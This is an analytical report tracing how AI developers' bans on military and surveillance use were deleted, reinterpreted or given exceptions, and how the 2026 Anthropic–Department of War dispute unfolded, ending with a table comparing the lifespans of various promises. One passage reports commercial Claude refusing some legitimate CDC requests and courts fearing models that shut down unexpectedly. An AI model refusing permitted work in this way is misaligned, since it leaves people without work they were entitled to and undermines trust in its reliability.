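Axon's board clearly influenced the company in 2019, when the technology was immature and Axon lost little by refusing it. The board had much less influence three years later. In May 2022 most of its members voted against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Within weeks, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced that Axon would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine members resigned in protest, which led Axon to pause the project. But by resigning they gave up their say in later decisions, and most of the people who had opposed face recognition in 2019 were gone when the Edmonton trial began.

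DeepMind's reviewers had unusual freedom, as they signed no non-disclosure agreements and could commission their own experts at the company's expense. They identified the danger from Alphabet months before the transfer, but they could not delay it and lost their role when it happened. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel was "unlikely to be the right structure" once Streams became part of a global effort. Google's own outside AI ethics council had lasted little more than a week in 2019 before the company dissolved it after protests over its membership.

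These boards could advise and publish, but none could veto a decision. They were most useful for putting awkward questions on record, so that outsiders could later compare the company's answers with its conduct.

Founders have a mixed record too. Acton and Koum cared enough about their promise to leave over it. Acton later told Forbes that their contract entitled them to all their Facebook shares early if Facebook started making money from WhatsApp without their consent. He gave up about $850 million by leaving before the shares were due. Enforcing the clause would have paid only the founders, not the users. At 23andMe, Wojcicki, a founder, came back with enough money to outbid a drug company and accepted conditions on the data. But she had also been in charge while the company was failing, and all seven of its independent directors had resigned in September 2024 after disagreeing with her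 about its future.

DeepMind's founders were still at the company when its promise came under strain. Suleyman, who had written in 2016 that patient data would never be associated with Google's products, was one of three people who signed the announcement that Streams was moving to Google.

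## How long did AI developers' bans on military and surveillance use last?

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each loosened a rule against military or intelligence uses of their AI. Google's rule was a promise about what the company itself would build. The other three companies' rules were in their usage policies, which state what customers may and may not do with a developer's models. Such a ban is also a promise to the public, because it implies that the developer will turn away customers who want the excluded use. But customers can break the ban without the developer noticing, and the developer can waive it for one customer while keeping it for everyone else.

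### Google's list of excluded applications

Google made its promise to calm its staff. The company was supplying the Pentagon with AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018, and dozens resigned in May, according to Kelleher (2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles (CBS News, *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*).

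Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", Google listed four areas:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks"
- weapons, and other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury"
- technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

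Only the first item let Google weigh benefits against harm, so the ban on weapons applied however useful they might be. In the same post, Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

This list might not have excluded Project Maven. Injuring people isn't obviously the "principal purpose" of software that picks out objects in a video, and Google had described its own software as "non-offensive". Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, is suspicious of that description. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she argues that the trigger is the part of an AI weapons system that uses the least AI.

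The pledge affected Google's business at first. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. In December 2022 it took a share of the successor contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

The wording of Google's 2018 list was poorly suited to cloud contracts. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) pointed out that Google was selling AI services to Israel's Ministry of Defense while promising to avoid overall harm and respect international law. A general-purpose cloud service has no principal purpose, so outsiders could not tell from the sale alone whether Google had broken its word. They would have needed to know how the ministry used the service. No documented contract clearly breached the weapons clause, so the promise's lifespan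 runs until Google removed it.

Google replaced the principles on 4 February 2025 and dropped the list of excluded applications, which had lasted just under six years and eight months. In Google's *Responsible AI*, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, one of the DeepMind founders who had moved Streams to Google, announced three new "core tenets" but did not mention that the list had gone. In its place, Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (quoted in Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Google also added a note to the top of the 2018 post, saying only that it had "made updates". Journalists had reported the deletion by the next day.

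When Google rewrote its list, it kept the reference to international law and human rights but dropped the items on weapons and surveillance. It now judges specific work by whether the benefits substantially outweigh the potential risks. In 2018 it applied that test to the first item on its list but not to weapons.

One reason Manyika and Hassabis gave was that AI had grown from a niche research topic into something becoming as pervasive as mobile phones. Another was that the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, among others, had published common frameworks that companies could follow. They also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", which they believed democracies should lead, and said companies should help support national security.

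The growth of AI is a good reason to revise a policy, but it doesn't obviously justify allowing weapons. The common frameworks don't replace the old list either, since they mostly cover how to manage risks, not which products to refuse. Human Rights Watch said that abandoning the limits would make it harder to hold anyone accountable for battlefield decisions. Parul Koul, president of the Alphabet Workers Union, complained that Google had not consulted its employees or the public.

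Google's strongest argument is about competition. If authoritarian states are arming themselves with AI, a company that refuses to help democratic armies may leave those armies weaker. But it doesn't explain why Google dropped the surveillance clause, which excluded only surveillance that violated accepted norms. A democracy should be able to defend itself without that kind of surveillance.

### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

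OpenAI's ban was wider than Google's and ended sooner. Shoker recalls "a complete prohibition on military use" when she joined the company in 2021. By May 2023, OpenAI's usage policies listed "Military and warfare" and "high risk government decision-making" among the forbidden uses.

It was already unclear whether OpenAI would enforce its ban. In March 2023, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the US military and other agencies, told a conference that he expected to combine this work with tools like ChatGPT. When The Intercept asked OpenAI how the ban would apply to the agency, a spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further.

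The Pentagon also got around the ban by experimenting with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service in 2023, according to WIRED's unnamed sources (Gizmodo, *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*). Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, said its own terms of service governed Azure OpenAI. Also in 2023, Microsoft proposed that the Defense Department use DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help build software for military operations, according to a presentation reported by The Intercept (2024).

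If the ban meant that armed forces would not use OpenAI's models, it failed in 2023, though the public did not learn of the tests until March 2026. If it applied only to OpenAI's direct customers, it lasted until OpenAI deleted it. OpenAI's lawyers would presumably prefer the second reading, but someone who read the page in 2023 had no reason to suspect that the ban might depend on which company sold access to the models.

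On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed the general ban on military use from its usage policies. It had previously banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", giving "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new policies told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example.

OpenAI did not announce this. In the policy's changelog, still visible in *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the update was meant "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". Two days later, The Intercept reported the deletion in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The change had mostly gone unnoticed until then, according to Palazzolo in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*.

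OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. He later added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The company told Army Technology that it "was not clear" whether the old policy would have allowed this. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, discussed the work publicly at Davos within a week of the policy rewrite, according to NBC San Diego.

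OpenAI's point about DARPA was reasonable, because the project aimed to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on, and few people would call that warfare. But DARPA had announced the project in August 2023, so OpenAI had joined a military agency's project while its ban on military use was still in force. The company could have solved the problem with an exception for defensive cybersecurity. Instead it removed the whole ban and called the new policy clearer, although Felix would not say whether the new rule against harm covered all military use.

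Critics focused on what the remaining wording would permit. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written a paper on AI risks with OpenAI researchers, thought the new policy put legality ahead of safety, since much of warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, expected OpenAI to support military operations as long as the work did not involve developing weapons, narrowly defined.

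Suchman's prediction held up well. By October 2024 OpenAI was pitching its products to the US military and national security agencies (Lazzaro, 2024, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*). That December it formed a partnership with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, to improve systems that detect and respond to hostile drones. OpenAI presented this as protecting American personnel, but such systems can destroy the drones they find, and most people would call them weapons. OpenAI could reconcile the work with its ban on developing weapons only by reinterpreting the ban narrowly. It did so eleven months after adopting the open-ended wording that made this possible.

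In June 2025 OpenAI announced a pilot programme with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), updated again that October, forbade customers to automate "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review" and listed national security among those areas. In less than two years OpenAI had gone from banning military use to setting conditions for it.

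Shoker, who often gave feedback on these policies inside the company, says that AI developers keep them vague to preserve "optionality" for their leaders. This is one former employee's opinion, but it fits the policies' wording. A ban on harming others leaves a company much more room to sell to an army than a ban on "military and warfare" does.

### Exceptions at Meta and Anthropic

Meta's Llama models are free to download, subject to a licence. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, the acceptable use policy forbade using the model for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage. On 4 November 2024, Meta announced an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. According to NDTV, more than a dozen agencies and companies would get access, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. A representative told Mobile World Live that Meta was also including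 agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

The ban had lasted about fifteen and a half months. Meta announced the change in a blog post by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, who argued that "responsible and ethical uses" of Llama would support American security and help to establish American open-source standards in a global race. Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, objected that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own policy. The objection is weak legally, because the owner of a licence can waive its terms. It is stronger if the policy is treated as a public promise, because anyone who took it at face value would have expected Meta to keep its models away from arms manufacturers.

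A more basic problem with Meta's ban was that it was hard to enforce. A few days before Meta's November 2024 announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool from an older Llama model. Meta said they had no permission, but it could not take back a model they had already downloaded. After the announcement, the ban therefore mainly restrained foreign armies that were willing to follow Meta's licence.

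Nobody knows how many users obey such licences. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined the licences of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. They found that developers were increasingly adopting restrictions on use, and argued that tools to track compliance are "urgently needed".

Anthropic wrote an exception into its policy. The version of its *Usage Policy* (2024) that took effect on 6 June barred customers from using its Claude models to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute weapons". It also barred tracking people without their consent, and named facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications" as examples. But near the top of the policy, Anthropic reserved the right to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adjusted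 these restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judged the safeguards adequate.

Anthropic announced the first such exceptions the same month. Selected agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", for instance to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence campaigns or give early warning of military activity. The company said its restrictions on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons would remain. For the time being, it also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2 on its own risk scale.

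Anthropic never promised in that version that its limits would apply fully to governments, because the same document contained both the ban and the power to make exceptions. This makes the policy more candid than Meta's, but harder to check. Meta had to contradict its published policy to allow military use, so people noticed, whereas Anthropic can widen an exception in a private contract without changing its public policy.

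In 2025 law enforcement agencies complained that Anthropic's limits on surveillance stifled their work, but the company kept them, Gizmodo reported, citing Semafor. That year Anthropic also agreed to build prototypes for the armed forces, as did OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, for uses including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting", according to The Intercept (2026). Anthropic's weapons ban was still in force at the end of 2025, nearly nineteen months after the June 2024 policy took effect and shortly before the Pentagon openly challenged the company's limits.

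| Developer | What it excluded | Change | Type | How the public learned | Lifespan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Weapons; surveillance violating accepted norms | Deleted, February 2025 | Withdrawal | Google announced new principles but not the deletion; press reported it by the next day | Just under 6 years 8 months |
| OpenAI | "Military and warfare" | Deleted, January 2024 | Withdrawal, described as clarification | No announcement; The Intercept reported it after 2 days | At least 2 years, or until 2023 if use through Microsoft counts |
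| OpenAI | Developing or using weapons | Counter-drone partnership, December 2024 | Reinterpretation | The companies announced the partnership | About 11 months in the 2024 wording |
| Meta | Military, warfare, espionage | US agencies and contractors allowed, November 2024 | Exception | Meta announced it | About 15½ months |
| Anthropic | Weapons; surveillance | Foreign intelligence analysis allowed for selected agencies, June 2024 | Exception | Anthropic announced it | None for intelligence work; weapons ban at least 19 months, less a few days |

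### Who keeps track of the changes

Companies announced the exceptions, which they could present as carefully limited, but said much less about the deletions. For example, OpenAI's changelog has thirteen entries from February 2021 to the end of 2025, some on matters as small as a rule on tools that generate tweets, but none mentions the military, including the ban or its removal.

An independent log of companies' terms would help people notice deletions. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* recorded the terms of 48 generative AI services twice a day from September 2023 until 1 December 2025. Students at the law clinic of Sciences Po, a French university, began the collection for a research project, and volunteers took it over when the project finished. Such a log records a deletion within hours, but somebody still has to read it and see why the deleted phrase mattered, as The Intercept's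 reporter did.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) compared 74 past versions of privacy policies from 11 companies and catalogued 3,463 edits to individual sentences, but no known study has tracked military clauses in the same way. The lifespans above therefore come from a few prominent companies whose changes reporters noticed, and smaller developers may have made similar changes that nobody recorded.

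*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) comes closest to a general finding. It concludes that developers' terms "typically become stricter over time", so much so that some prevent academics from testing how AI performs in sensitive work such as police interviews. Military clauses, however, became looser over the same period. One likely reason is that defence ministries have the bargaining power to negotiate their own terms, while researchers who dislike the terms can only go elsewhere.

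### Why the bans gave way

Google and Meta both cited international competition to justify their changes. Four companies changed their rules within thirteen months, which gives this explanation some support, since the timing would be an odd coincidence if each had acted for purely internal reasons. But rivalry with China was not new in 2024, and Google had made its pledge despite it. Competition between the companies probably mattered more. Once OpenAI had dropped its ban and survived the criticism, its rivals risked less by doing the same and could lose customers if they didn't.

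Revenue is an obvious motive for relaxing the bans, though the early sums were modest. OpenAI's pilot was worth up to $200 million, which was small for a company taking in billions of dollars a year by 2025, although it may have hoped that larger contracts would follow. Meta had even less to gain from direct sales, because it was giving Llama away. Google had more at stake because governments were buying AI together with cloud computing, so a rule that kept it from selling them AI could also lose it their cloud contracts.

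The companies' leaders may also have sincerely changed their minds about national security. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made many people in the technology industry more willing to help Western armies. If this explanation is right, the changes should be narrow, favouring democratic governments and keeping other limits in place. Meta's exception for the United States and four allies roughly fits, as does Anthropic's for foreign intelligence. Google's and OpenAI's deletions fit poorly, because neither company limited the change to democracies.

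OpenAI's ban looks most like a promise made before anyone wanted the excluded use. In 2021 the military had little interest in its models, so OpenAI gave up nothing by making it. By March 2023 intelligence officials were talking openly about ChatGPT, and OpenAI dropped the ban ten months later. Meta's ban may have been similar. It grouped the military with the nuclear industry and espionage, which suggests a lawyer's list of risky customers more than a considered position on war. Google, by contrast, already had a military customer when it made its pledge, and it gave up a contract. Its pledge lasted much longer than OpenAI's or Meta's ban.

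The best explanation for that difference is pressure from Google's staff, who had forced the company to make the promise and, for some years, could plausibly punish the company for breaking it. Their leverage then weakened. Google cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023, and in April 2024 it dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Ten months later it dropped the pledge without a revolt on the scale of 2018. There is little evidence for this explanation, however. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes that some companies cite their employees' ethical concerns when they avoid defence work, but that there is little research on the effect beyond individual cases. Staff pressure also can't explain why the bans at OpenAI and Meta ended, since no comparable protest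 had produced them.

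## What happened when the US government demanded that AI developers drop their limits in 2026?

Some AI developers voluntarily loosened their military bans in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from all federal work, while OpenAI signed a contract that it said protected the same limits.

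### From supplier to supply-chain risk

Until early 2026 Anthropic was in good standing with the military. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the company had received a top-secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google and xAI received awards of the same size, as OpenAI had in June.

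Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California wrote in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as well as the foreign intelligence analysis the company had accepted in 2024. In June 2024 Anthropic had said that its limits on malicious cyber operations would remain. Either it had since dropped those limits for the military, or it did not regard American military hacking as malicious.

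In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

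Amodei defended the limit on autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it and a mistake could be grave. A better model might remove that objection. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", an objection that only a better law would remove.

On 9 January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act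 to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradict each other, since compelling Anthropic to supply Claude implies that the department needs a product it would otherwise label too dangerous to buy.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

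The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

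Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the company received the letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why two courts could reach opposite results

Hegseth had used two laws. Section 3252 of the military code, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power over federal purchasing. A company must challenge an exclusion under the 2018 Act within 60 days in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in that court and one before Judge Lin in San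 Francisco.

Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or otherwise subvert it. She held that Congress meant the section to cover covert acts, and that a company's open insistence on contract terms is not a covert act.

The government's justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and that the department tests each new model before use. The government then stopped relying on Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

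That left distrust as the only reason specific to Anthropic. Michael had written that the risk grew when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which Lin took as direct evidence that the government was punishing speech. The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying anything publicly. The timing partly supports this, because Amodei had been speaking about AI safety for years and the government acted only when he rejected the contract. But the military's terms had contained the same two limits for two years, and nobody had called them a danger until the dispute became public.

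Lin also found that the government should have let Anthropic respond before punishing it. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use posed a national-security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic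 fitted the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

Both results can stand because the courts reviewed different orders under different laws, and neither court has to follow the other. The 2018 Act refers to a risk from "any person", while section 3252 requires "an adversary", so the newer law is easier to apply to a supplier that wishes the country no harm.

The two rulings are also compatible in practice. Lin set aside the older designation and the ban on contractors and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order, but she left the department free to choose its suppliers. The D.C. Circuit allowed the department to keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors build for it. A contractor should therefore be able to use Claude for its payroll but not in software it is writing for the army.

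The courts disagree about whether the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Judge Lin found that it had, while the D.C. Circuit found that the government had acted because Anthropic refused contract terms. Reason used this distinction in its headline, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The full court has overturned rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit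 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably rehear this one. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. No settlement is known.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February 2026, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company announced three red lines, which are uses it says it will refuse whatever the customer offers. The contract lets the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes" and ties each limit to existing law and policy. OpenAI added to the contract on 2 March and published general principles for national security work on 8 July.

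| Subject | Red line announced in February | Contract text of 28 February | Later text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | No directing autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them where law or department policy requires human control | July: no attacks on targets the system selects itself without "appropriate" human authorisation and human-set limits |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | March: no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
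| High-stakes decisions | No automated ones | None that existing rules reserve for a human | July: none with direct consequences for a person's rights, liberty or safety without human judgment |

The March additions closed a gap concerning purchased data. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, and the department could have argued that data on open sale was not "private information". The new clause prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans and explicitly covers purchased data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

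Because the clause uses the words "deliberate" and "intentionally", an analyst who asks the system to search foreign messages and incidentally receives a good deal about Americans has probably still not broken it. Anthropic had warned in its own negotiations that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended.

The July principles also cover this contract, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). They are stricter than the February text in some ways. For example, they rule out letting AI automatically determine that a person meets the legal standard for arrest or detention.

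The principles on weapons are looser than the red line. OpenAI wrote that proper human judgment requires people to make informed decisions beforehand about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other conditions of use, but not "a human decision on every discrete system action". OpenAI does not rule out using its models for targeting, though it promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of the process.

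The military reason for this exception is sensible, because a ship's crew facing fifty incoming drones cannot approve every shot. But the red line OpenAI announced in February had no conditions: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The company says its February restrictions are consistent with the July principles. That is true if the red line never meant more than the contract clause behind it. Taken literally, the red line lasted just over four months before OpenAI made an exception.

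OpenAI expects its decisions on particular projects to build up "like a common law system". It says it will share those precedents within the company and directly communicate any changes to the principles. Outsiders may therefore know the rule but not the cases that show what OpenAI considers "appropriate" human judgment.

### Working through the weapons clause

Under the contract, OpenAI's system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". For example, the department might want a model to decide which incoming aircraft an air base's missiles should hit. The clause would not apply if an officer approved each launch, because the model would not be directing the weapons independently. Even if the model launched missiles by itself, the clause would apply only if some rule required human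 control.

The contract cites Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it does not ban them. The department could say that the base commander exercised that judgment by switching the system on. The clause therefore forbids officers to break the department's rules but adds little to those rules, which the department itself writes.

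OpenAI says that rewriting the rules would not help the department, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date in a sentence about testing, but the sentence containing the prohibition mentions "Department policy" without a date. An unpublished clause may settle the point.

OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. It runs the system in the cloud, not on weapons or other local devices, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This argument is good for a drone that may lose its signal, but much weaker for a missile battery wired to a base's network, which could receive its targets from a data centre hundreds of miles away.

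OpenAI is better placed than Anthropic was to detect a breach. It runs classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests, and says its staff with security clearances will be "in the loop". Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or read the risk scores that its monitoring software recorded, so it had to trust the military to respect its limits.

A classifier can flag a request for a list of targets, but the flag does not show who will approve the strike or under what policy. OpenAI's staff would therefore often have to ask the department whether a use complied. If they found a breach, the company could end the contract, but secrecy rules would probably prevent it from telling the public why. No breach is known, but because the work is classified, this is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

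### Google and xAI

Google and xAI appear to have accepted the government's standard. Press reports in late February said xAI had agreed to allow all lawful uses of its Grok models on classified systems. In April, Google reportedly signed a classified agreement on similar terms. The agreement reportedly says the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

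Neither company is known to have published its contract, so outsiders cannot compare the wording as they can with OpenAI's contract. Google had dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance a year earlier, so it had no public promise left to break. Some Google and OpenAI employees nevertheless filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic.

### Should a supplier be able to limit an army?

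The government's main argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and soldiers need to know that a tool will work when they receive a lawful order. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), which addresses Lin's ruling, Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier that takes the business and "reserves control over lawful military uses".

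Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If his account is right, an officer might have needed the company's permission in the middle of an operation, and Anthropic's red lines were less firm than they sounded, because the company was prepared to lift them case by case.

The fear that a model might refuse to work has some basis too. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. The military used a separate version and tested it beforehand. The danger was therefore probably smaller than the D.C. Circuit's majority feared, although no test can cover everything that happens in a war.

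Anthropic responds that declining to sell something is not a veto. Its lawyer told the appeals judges in May that if Claude does not meet the government's needs, the government can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Makers also tend to know best what their products cannot do safely, which is a strong argument for the limit on weapons.

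The argument is weaker for the limit on surveillance, where Amodei's main complaint was that the law had fallen behind. The government can reply that Congress, not a contractor, should fix the law. But Congress may take years, and in the meantime "all lawful uses" lets the department's own lawyers decide, often in secret, how much an outdated law permits. A supplier that thinks the result would be wrong has a reasonable case for not taking part.

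OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, but wrote in July that decisions about force and privacy belong to governments that answer to the public and act within the law.

The accountability argument supports the government's right to buy a different model, which Anthropic never disputed, but it gives much less support to punishing the company's unrelated business. The argument would be stronger if every capable developer insisted on the same limits, because a few companies would then be setting military policy. That was not the case in February, when Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from".

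### The price of refusing

Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other military clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was suing over these losses, but more than a hundred business customers contacted it about the measures, and one partner moved a project for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because she had already suspended the measures by then.

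Google's pledge cost it much less in 2018, when it gave up its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract but kept the rest of its business. In most of the earlier cases, those who made a promise were tempted by what they could gain from breaking it. In 2026, the government, as the customer, also raised the cost of keeping it. Anthropic could plan for losing a $200 million agreement, but hardly for losing every client that also sold to the military.

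The courts then reduced that cost. Lin's injunction came four weeks after Trump's order, and a smaller company that depended on defence work might not have survived that long or been able to afford two lawsuits. The courts' protection is incomplete. After the September ruling, lawyers advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

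EFF argued that the sanctions sent "a clear signal" to other companies to do as the government wished. That is plausible, but OpenAI reached its deal on the day the sanctions began and xAI had reportedly agreed before then, so ordinary commercial interest could explain both decisions. EFF also described a later order as part of the same campaign. That order barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models and led the company to shut them down for a time. The administration cited security concerns, so it is unclear whether the order was another penalty for refusing.

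The dispute also does not show how much pressure Anthropic would withstand. Michael thought a deal was very close on 4 March, and the compromise the two sides were considering is not known. Anthropic has not announced any exception to its two limits since, so they are a surviving case, about two and a half years old if counted from its June 2024 policy. But Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude during that time, so it could not have known whether the department was respecting the limits. If Anthropic refused any work, the department could take it to a supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses.

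## What predicts whether a promise erodes or survives?

Among the promises followed so far, those written into statutes mostly outlasted ministers' assurances and company policies. Some others lasted because the excluded use was hard to carry out. Crises and takeovers preceded only a few of the endings, though they get most of the attention. These findings are tentative because the cases are few and were not chosen at random.

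### Twenty promises compared

The table lists cases from shortest to longest lifespan. A plus sign marks a surviving case. A "crisis" here means a new war, attack or other sudden emergency that officials gave as a reason for ending the promise.

| Promise | Start | End | Lifespan | Legal form | Who controlled it | Crisis first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German guest lists: no police use | Nov 2020 | Nov 2020 | Under 1 week | Statute | Restaurants, health offices | No |
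| Australian tax file number: Tax Office only | May 1988 | Nov 1988 | 6 months | Minister's assurance | Tax Office | No |
| TraceTogether: contact tracing only | Jun 2020 | By Jan 2021 | 7 months | Ministers' assurance | Singapore government | No |
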